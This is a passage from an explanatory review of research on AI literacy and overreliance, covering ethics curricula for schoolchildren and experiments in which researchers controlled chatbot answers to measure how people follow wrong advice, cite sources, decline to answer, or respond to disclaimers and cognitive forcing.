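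With a visit every evening and three in the daytime, travel rises by 210 minutes to 7 × 50 + 3 × 20 = 410 minutes a week, which adds 70 minutes for each sibling. They might accept that, or ask a neighbour to call in on some evenings. They might also find out that their father would prefer an alarm for the pills and some time to himself. A chatbot can calculate these options, and a good one may ask about the evenings without prompting, but it can't take the pills into account unless someone mentions them.

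Comparing the two cases suggests five questions that a user can ask about any system that claims to have found the best answer:

| Question | Hospital programme | Care visits |
|---|---|---|
| What is it maximising or minimising? | Accuracy in predicting next year's spending | Minutes of travel |
| For whom? | Health systems and insurers trying to control costs | The siblings who travel |
| What does it leave out? | Illness that has gone untreated | The pills, and what the father wants |
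| Who chose the goal? | The manufacturer, following industry practice | The sibling who typed the request |
| What result would count as failure? | Sicker patients ranking below healthier ones | An evening when he misses his pills |

People should answer the last question before they see the result, because they may lower their standards to fit a neat plan. The fourth question has a different answer in each case. The hospital's goal came with the software it bought, but the sibling wrote the narrow goal into the request, so chatbot users need to question their own instructions too. Sometimes these questions will lead a person to accept the AI's answer. For example, someone who only wants the fastest route to the airport can follow the directions.

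### Where the questions run into trouble

Users often can't find out what a system's goal is. Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep software of this kind secret, so outsiders can only guess why it goes wrong. The researchers had unusual access to the software's inputs, predictions and target. A patient at the same hospital could have asked all five questions and learned nothing. Even a patient who knew the target could not have seen the racial gap, which the researchers found in records on nearly 50,000 people.

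Sometimes people can infer a system's goal from how the business makes money. Quartz's *MIT developed a course to teach tweens about the ethics of AI* reports that a teacher asked a group of 10- to 14-year-olds what YouTube's recommendation algorithm was for. "To get us to see more ads," one replied. When the goal is less obvious, people can at least put the questions to whoever bought the system, though they may need an institution to get answers. In the same course reader, *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) proposes rotating panels of experts and affected people to investigate what algorithms do.

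Lack of expertise is a more limited problem, because it mostly concerns means rather than ends. The siblings may not know whether their father can safely take his pills in the morning, and they should ask a pharmacist. But a pharmacist can't tell them how much he minds being alone. People can also misjudge their own ends, as the woman with the step counter shows, so it can help to ask a friend who knew what they wanted at the start.

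Children seem at least partly able to question whether an efficient system serves what matters. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* found that some pupils who gave neutral answers to questions about AI ethics thought right and wrong depended on the purpose, the context and the people involved. They could recognise conflicting values but had trouble reaching a definite view, so asking a good question about a goal seems easier than deciding what to do with the answer.

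A user might also ask the chatbot what it was trying to achieve. Its answer will probably be plausible but may not describe what shaped the plan. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, cite earlier findings that models express values inconsistently. They add that nobody has shown that models' answers to values surveys match their behaviour. Examining the plan is more reliable. The siblings can count the evening visits, or ask for a second plan with a different goal and compare the two.

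Efficiency is often part of what matters. Siblings who spend hours on buses may start skipping visits, and a hospital that saves money on one patient can treat another. The five questions allow for this by helping people see what they gain and lose by choosing efficiency. Seven evening visits take 70 minutes a week from each sibling. The repaired hospital software's target still included cost as well as health.

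### Lessons with sandwiches and YouTube

Most attempts to teach these questions have taken place in schools. *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students* (Payne, 2019) contains about 13 hours of activities, most of which need no computer, for children aged roughly 10 to 14. Blakeley Payne developed them at the MIT Media Lab and ran the course that Quartz described. Its objectives include understanding the word "optimization", recognising that people decide what a system is for, and distinguishing a system's advertised goal from its true one.

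In an early lesson, students write instructions for making the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and then the teacher has them replace "best" with another word. Most choose something like "tastiest". The teacher points out that students who included putting the ingredients away were optimising for tidiness, and those who cut the bread into fun shapes were optimising for playfulness. The class then discusses what Google's search algorithm is optimising for.

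In the next lesson, students draw an "ethical matrix". They list the *stakeholders* (everyone the sandwich affects) down the side and the values those people might hold across the top. They mark the squares where a person holds a value, and use the pattern to choose a goal. The first matrix has one person and one value, and the last has five of each. Teachers encourage students to look beyond parents and dentists to grocers and farmers, and ask them whether choosing a goal gets harder as the matrix grows. In a matrix for the care visits, the column for travel time would have marks beside the three siblings and none beside their father, making the gap in the plan easy to see. Students later draw a matrix for YouTube's recommendations, pick a new goal and build a paper model of the redesigned site. *Decoding Design Agendas* (DiPaola, Payne and Breazeal, 2020) presented an ethical design activity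 for the same age group.

The pilot's results are encouraging but modest. Payne (2020), in *Can my algorithm be my opinion?*, reports that students went from seeing AI as an objective tool to seeing it as both objective and subjective. They also named more stakeholders and designed systems around those people's values. Payne concludes that students can become "conscientious consumers" of AI. But the students had just spent hours practising naming stakeholders, so naming more of them is weak evidence that they would question an unfamiliar system months later without a teacher's prompt.

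*Developing Middle School Students' AI Literacy* (Lee, Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes a 30-hour online workshop that taught 31 students about AI concepts, ethics and careers. Scores on a test of AI concepts rose by about half a standard deviation, but the statistics imply that only 18 students took it both before and after the workshop. The researchers also measured attitudes to AI and careers, but they gave no scored test of whether students could question a system's purpose, and they report no comparison group. In interviews and discussions, some students talked about bias and fairness, and one said that people think of Google as always right. Zhang, Lee and colleagues, in *Integrating Ethics and Career Futures with Technical Learning to Promote AI Literacy*, found that nearly half of students finished a similar workshop describing AI as having personal, career and social implications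 as well as technical ones. This change in how students explain AI may or may not affect how they use it.

In a related set of lessons, *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* reports that students thought of 100 beneficial and 85 harmful uses for a type of generative AI. This shows that they could imagine consequences, but not whether they could tell which ones mattered most. Teachers now have shorter versions of the matrix too. Everyday AI offers the sandwich exercise as a 10-minute activity, compared with 45 minutes in the original curriculum. That may be enough to introduce the idea, but it leaves little time to argue about whose values should take priority.

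Newer courses emphasize these conflicts more, and the international AI literacy framework for schools has a domain called "Shape AI". *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes a course that treats ethical judgment as a core objective. Students weigh efficiency against fairness in hiring, healthcare and public services, then state the conditions under which they would allow a system and the safeguards they would require. In *Agents of ViTAL* (2026), students play a game about a school deciding whether to adopt an AI system, and hear from simulated stakeholders. Its developers report strong engagement and substantive ethical reasoning in a pilot with 80 ninth-graders. Students can tell that something is in dispute when a game is built around a dilemma, but this is harder to notice when a chatbot gives them a schedule that looks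 finished.

Adults have had less of this teaching than schoolchildren. In the review *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), every study on teaching about AI's stakeholders and the intentions behind its design took place in schools. University courses like Stoyanovich and Wood's cover the hospital case, but they are for people who may build such systems, whereas most adults will only use them.

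### Telling users that an AI has values

A quicker approach is to tell adults, before they start work, that an AI has values of its own. Gao and colleagues tested this with 149 people, 76 in the United States and 73 in India. Each wrote two short pieces, such as one about a favourite food or a request for leave, while OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested how to continue. The researchers had asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey and plotted its answers as bar charts, showing, for example, how important it rated family, work and religion.

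The study had four groups. The first saw no chart. The second saw the chart and then wrote. The third answered the same survey about their own values before seeing the chart and writing. The fourth also answered the survey first, but saw their own values beside the AI's. The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI.

That share was 36.4% in the group without a chart and 23.8% in the group that saw the chart without taking the survey first, a relative drop of about 35%. It fell in both countries, from 51.0% to 35.7% in India and from 21.9% to 11.3% in the United States. The texts in this group also resembled one another less. Across all three groups that saw a chart, reliance was about 20% lower on average, but only the group that took the survey after writing differed significantly from the group without a chart. Showing people how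 their own values compared with the AI's, which the researchers had expected to work best, did not reduce reliance further.

The main result is hard to interpret because the group without a chart took the values survey before writing, while the group with the large drop took it afterwards, so the chart was not the only difference between them. The third group saw the chart but also took the survey first, which makes it a cleaner comparison with the group without a chart, and its drop was not significant. Judging from the reported statistics, the researchers also appear to have counted each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

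It is also unclear why participants rejected suggestions. Most of GPT-4o's suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, so a clash of values can't have been the main reason. The chart may have generally reminded participants to write for themselves, which could help someone describing a family holiday, where a more personal text is often better. But these tasks had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure overreliance or show whether people had become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

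## Experiments in which the AI is confidently wrong

To measure overreliance, researchers need an AI that gives some wrong answers. An ordinary chatbot tends to fail on hard questions that people would often get wrong anyway, so when someone consults it and answers wrongly, researchers can't tell whether the chatbot caused the mistake. They therefore secretly control the chatbot's answers. In the fullest version of the design, they randomly choose whether a participant sees a right or a wrong answer to a given question, and compare both cases with people who answer alone. The questions are equally hard in all three cases, so a clear gap in accuracy must come from the AI.

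### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 participants. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

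Some participants had a GPT-4o chatbot from OpenAI beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 people had the chatbot and got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong.

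These figures include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, almost half of the total. When people did open it, they followed 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot. They asked for and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was faulty. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that people tend to reach unaided. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all these puzzles, or by about 27 points on those where people opened the chat, if we assume that an unopened chat had no effect. People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they asked for, but without the chatbot they would have solved only about 27 of those 80 puzzles.

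Having the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people who worked alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after every puzzle, and confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

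People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test resisted the faulty chatbot better, as did those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking. In the second experiment, however, neither trait predicted whether people followed the chatbot once they had asked it. Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their trust may partly have been a result of following the chatbot.

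Shaw and Nave count it as cognitive surrender whenever someone follows a chatbot's wrong answer. Across all the experiments, people surrendered in 73.2% of the cases in which they consulted a faulty chatbot. This measure can't distinguish someone who pasted in the answer from someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one puzzle everyone attempted without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. People in a hurry did not open the chat more often, and they followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). In the pooled data, though, they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points lower than people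 without time pressure.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither payment nor feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
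| Right answers when the chatbot was faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct advice followed, if they asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Faulty advice rejected, if they asked | 20.0% | 42.3% |

In the last two rows, people rejected twice as much wrong advice and followed slightly more of the right advice. They got better at telling the two apart, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach judgment.

But people also became much better at the puzzles themselves. A faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and 19 points in the group with payment and feedback, compared with solving a puzzle alone. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so the difference between the two drops could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller.

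The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and the two have different implications for teaching. Payment gives people a reason to try harder, while feedback shows them that this chatbot makes mistakes and that the obvious answer to these puzzles is usually wrong. A teacher can provide feedback during a lesson, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may never learn that its answer was wrong.

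### Declining to answer

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right, but not whether they were willing to leave a question unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so that a model trained on text would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. Participants never saw its name.

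In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model failed to reply to about one request in ten, so for the second experiment, Study 1b, the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random. There, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

In the remaining three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, the researchers repeated this rule beside every question. In Study 4, they also displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results.

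| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People stopped declining to answer even when they had not asked for advice. The lower rates of declining without AI in Study 2 may be due to participants also rating their confidence after each question, which Marcoccia and colleagues suspect encouraged guessing.

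Among the unpaid participants in Study 2, wrong answers rose from 55% of questions without AI to 89% with it, while declined questions fell from 17% to 1% and right answers fell from 28% to 10%. About half of the additional errors therefore replaced an "I don't know", and the rest replaced right answers. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

The unpaid groups with AI seem to have copied almost everything it told them. One of the 18 stored answers was correct by the researchers' own marking key, giving the colour of a cartoon turtle as green. Another was arguably correct, describing the football kit as white with blue trim when the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every answer would score about 6% or 11%, depending on whether the second was marked correct, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

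Some of the drop in declining may have little to do with suspending judgment, because the researchers counted blank replies and random typing as declining. A bored participant earning 30 pence for the survey might leave a blank when working alone but copy the AI's answer when one was available.

### Why payment improved accuracy but not restraint

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline questions more often, but would have less effect on people with AI. Payment raised the share of declined questions by 4 to 9 points without AI and by up to 6 points with it, but the difference between those effects was not significant in any of the three experiments. People with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

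Payment raised accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 points. In Studies 2 and 3, paid participants asked for advice on fewer questions. In Study 2, for example, they asked on an average of 4.93 out of six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. In Study 4 they could not avoid the advice, so they must have overruled it more often. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. But if paid participants had improved mainly by using a search engine, payment should also have helped the groups without AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 it did not.

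The payment rule helps explain why people looked for better answers but seldom declined to answer. It gave them a reason to improve their answers, but not to withhold an answer they already believed. The rule is the one Kalai and colleagues proposed for scoring language models, with the confidence threshold set at 50%, so people gain on average by answering whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that confidence had been accurate, they would have earned an average of 4.7 cents per answer and given up that money by declining. In fact, they got 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, so they lost about 38 cents over the six questions and would have done better to decline them all.

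This explanation is incomplete, because people don't apply the threshold strictly. Paid participants without AI answered 79% of the questions, although they reported an average confidence of 37.7. They may have enjoyed guessing, or found 10 cents too little to worry about. A penalty of 90 cents would be a stronger test, since answering would then earn money on average only above 90% confidence.

### A sensible habit in the wrong place

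Nobody told the participants that the AI was unreliable, and their experience outside the laboratory probably suggested that it was reliable. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the six film questions to several leading models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the researchers' key, while people working alone averaged fewer than two. Participants who assumed that the unnamed AI was as good as a leading chatbot had good reason to prefer its answers to their own, and a confidence of about 76 would have been slightly too low.

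The puzzles raise the same problem, because Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to fail. Their figures also let us estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before people who use it this way come out ahead. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, their accuracy will be

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*)

per cent. This exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone once *a* is above about 0.36. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and people who had it did do slightly better overall than people who worked alone. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of about 69%. Most of the shortfall would come from not asking the chatbot, and very little from following its mistakes.

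Both sets of experiments show that a wrong answer from an AI can lead people to abandon a right answer or an honest "I don't know". We can't infer from them how often this happens in ordinary use, where errors are much rarer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Researchers could distinguish sensible reliance from blind acceptance by varying the AI's accuracy between groups, letting people find out how accurate it is, and checking whether they follow the less accurate AI less often.

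Habit is a weaker excuse for following the chatbot on the puzzles than on the film questions, because anyone can check the price of the ball in a few seconds by adding up the two prices. Even with payment and immediate feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers they asked for, although they had only a handful of puzzles in which to learn that the chatbot was unreliable. Someone who has never seen *Bend It Like Beckham* can't check the uniform from memory, and can only judge whether the chatbot is likely to be right. They would have a reason to doubt it if they knew that models are trained mostly on text and that few people write about minor visual details. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest testing whether teaching people how and when models fail would make them willing to say "I don't know" again.

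### Judging one's own performance with AI

People also need to know how well they are doing with a chatbot's help, or they won't see any reason to change how they use it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied this without planting errors in the AI's answers. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and a large earlier sample of people without AI had averaged 9.5.

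The researchers' second experiment suggests that ChatGPT did not make people overconfident. It had its own group without AI, and they promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 |

The group with ChatGPT and the group without it both overestimated their scores by almost four questions, because ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. The groups were also about equally poor at telling which of their answers were right. People were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

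*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found no clear effect of AI on self-knowledge, using a different measure. In its experiment, 704 people practised a task with or without AI and predicted their scores on a final test. On average they predicted scores that were too low, and their errors did not differ significantly between groups. The large rises in confidence in the film experiments may therefore depend partly on having a ready answer on the screen.

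In the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, and their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. This finding about AI literacy is worrying for teaching, but both correlations were only about 0.2 in size, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. The link with overestimation was weaker for the ability to appraise AI critically, and not significant for practical skill in using it. People also rated their own knowledge of AI, and someone who rates themselves generously on that may do the same on logic.

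In the Finnish research institute HIIT's article *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. The results fit that view, but they come from comparing people who already differed in how much they thought they knew. None of the participants received a lesson, so we can't tell from the study what a good one would do.

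## Experiments on how and when the answer is shown

Researchers can also change the words around an AI's answer, the evidence attached to it, or when it appears, without training the people who use it. Their experiments show which cues mislead people and which habits a course might teach. The test of each change is whether people get better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than merely following more or less of all advice.

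### Words of doubt and long explanations

The phrase before an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgments, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Words of doubt can therefore help, provided they appear with the answers that are wrong.

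In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which 301 people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Participants read the model's explanation but did not see the probability it had computed for its answer. On a measure of how well right answers were distinguished from wrong ones, where guessing scores 50% and perfect judgment scores 100%, the models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. People who read the ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%.

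In the second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but did not improve discrimination. Confidence was highest with a long explanation, lower with a short one, and lowest when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

To simulate a chatbot that expresses doubt at the right moments, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing when to doubt an answer is little help to someone who can only guess at another. When participants in these experiments gave a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of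 the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

An AI's expressions of doubt are more useful when people can look things up. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people answered yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. The AI was wrong on half the questions. For one group, the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to the start of a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers, so the phrase gave no information about which answers were wrong. This group still got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers without the phrase.

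The phrase seems to have reminded participants to check. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers in which the AI expressed doubt and 23% of the others. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 52% of the time if it had expressed doubt and 44% if it had not. When the AI was right, expressing doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. The group took no longer overall but was less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). People with no AI did at least as well, getting 74.2% right.

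### Explanations and sources

Explanations and sources both make an answer look better supported, but they affect judgment differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI answered half of them wrongly. The researchers randomly varied whether its reply included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

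| Theta's reply | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with more wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both kinds of answer, so it mainly made people more trusting. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People therefore became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

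Sources slowed people down only slightly, by about 11 seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. The delay may have been longer for wrong answers because some people were trying to resolve a contradiction they had found. People also rated replies with sources as better justified and more helpful. But sources made them more confident even in the answers they gave after wrong advice, and they opened a link for only about 28% of the replies that had sources and no explanation.

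A link can persuade people who never open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations increased people's trust in a chatbot's answers, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

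Explanations can also help if they contain a mistake that readers can spot. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said "yes" to the Brazil question, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People followed these wrong answers less often than the others. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and three questions are few, but comparing an answer with its explanation takes seconds and would be easy to teach. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

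### Forty-six doctors and their citations

Experts can misread citations as well. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. The researchers built an assistant, CORA, that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then uses the language model Llama-4 Scout to answer from the passages it finds.

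Each doctor first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, one at a time. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support it. They then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences in the passages and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so that doctors would judge the text and not the reputation of its source.

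The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven doctors improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Even so, they did no better than CORA alone, which had answered about 86% of the questions in the pool correctly.

The researchers then looked at the cases where CORA could make a difference. In 171 of them the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 48 the doctor was right and CORA was wrong.

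| Doctor's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When doctors saw support for the advice in a citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise.

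A citation can do both because doctors seem to have followed one rule, which was to switch to CORA's answer if the cited passage appeared to support it. This rule helped them sort good advice from bad, since they saw support in 71% of the cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, compared with 48% of the cases where CORA was wrong and they were right. But once they saw support, they switched almost as readily to a wrong answer as to a right one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the misleading passages were on the right subject, such as the right disease or drug, but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

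We can't conclude that the citations caused the doctors to switch, because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be from 17% to 53%. Every doctor also saw citations and had a second look at every question, so we can't tell how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations, the answer or the extra thought.

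In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The questions used in that experiment probably explain part of the difference. People can check on a web page whether two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but a passage about a skin disease may fit several diagnoses.

This suggests a more demanding habit than opening the link, which is to ask whether the cited page would be any different if the answer were wrong. Suppose the club treasurer's chatbot says the club doesn't need to register for sales tax, and cites an official page about clubs and tax. If the page only explains how to register, its content would be the same whether or not the club had to, so it doesn't support the answer even though it is on the right subject.

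### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach changes the order of events. *Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgment during a decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

Before chatbots became common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of showing people an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion.

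When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing designs. With the forcing designs, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but it was 49% among people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment is no reason to prefer a delay to answering first.

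Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly 5 points on the meals the AI got right, which cancelled most of the 19-point gain on those it got wrong. People became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but the benefit depended on the AI being wrong often. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 4 points, though this estimate is rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages.

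Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked or trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share who completed the whole task correctly rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

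Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

### Prompts that challenge the user

A chatbot can also remind people to check its answer, or make them work the answer out themselves. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three such changes in a 2024 experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which the researchers had made either right or wrong, and answered again.

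One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". For a third, red and pink highlighting marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw an argument or calculation that stopped short of the answer, so they had to finish it themselves. On the logic questions, people changed their answers to match the advice at these rates:

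| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly made people less trusting. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it took hardly any extra time. But this was the one significant result of its kind among twelve comparisons across the two tasks, so it may be a fluke. Each person saw the disclaimer on only a few questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

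None of the changes helped people tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice on the jars. When the advice left out the final sum, people became less willing to use it, whether or not it was helpful. They moved towards helpful estimates 67% of the time instead of 91%, and towards unhelpful ones 57% instead of 85%. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. All three changes made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

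Writing is harder to study because a text is rarely simply right or wrong. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people each do two writing tasks about a short story, one of them with an AI suggestion. The suggestions moved people's wording, structure and tone closer to the AI's, especially when the AI supplied a full answer instead of bullet points. But the full answers and the bullet points were used for different tasks, so the format may not explain the difference.

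The researchers then built an editor in which writers paste any AI text they have consulted. Bars beside the draft show how closely it resembles that text and update as the writer types. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One kept trying to lower the bars, while another noticed that they "could rely more" on the AI.

The bars made these students more aware of what they were borrowing, but the trial did not measure whether they chose better suggestions or wrote better texts. Because the bars measure resemblance, a student can also lower them by rewording a weak argument without asking whether it is sound.

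### Whether design can replace education

There is a good case for improving the systems instead of training their users. A prompt appears when people need it, whereas they may forget a lesson when they are in a hurry. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which steps added at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common reasoning errors did. A developer who adds good sources can also help millions of people, including those who would never take a course.

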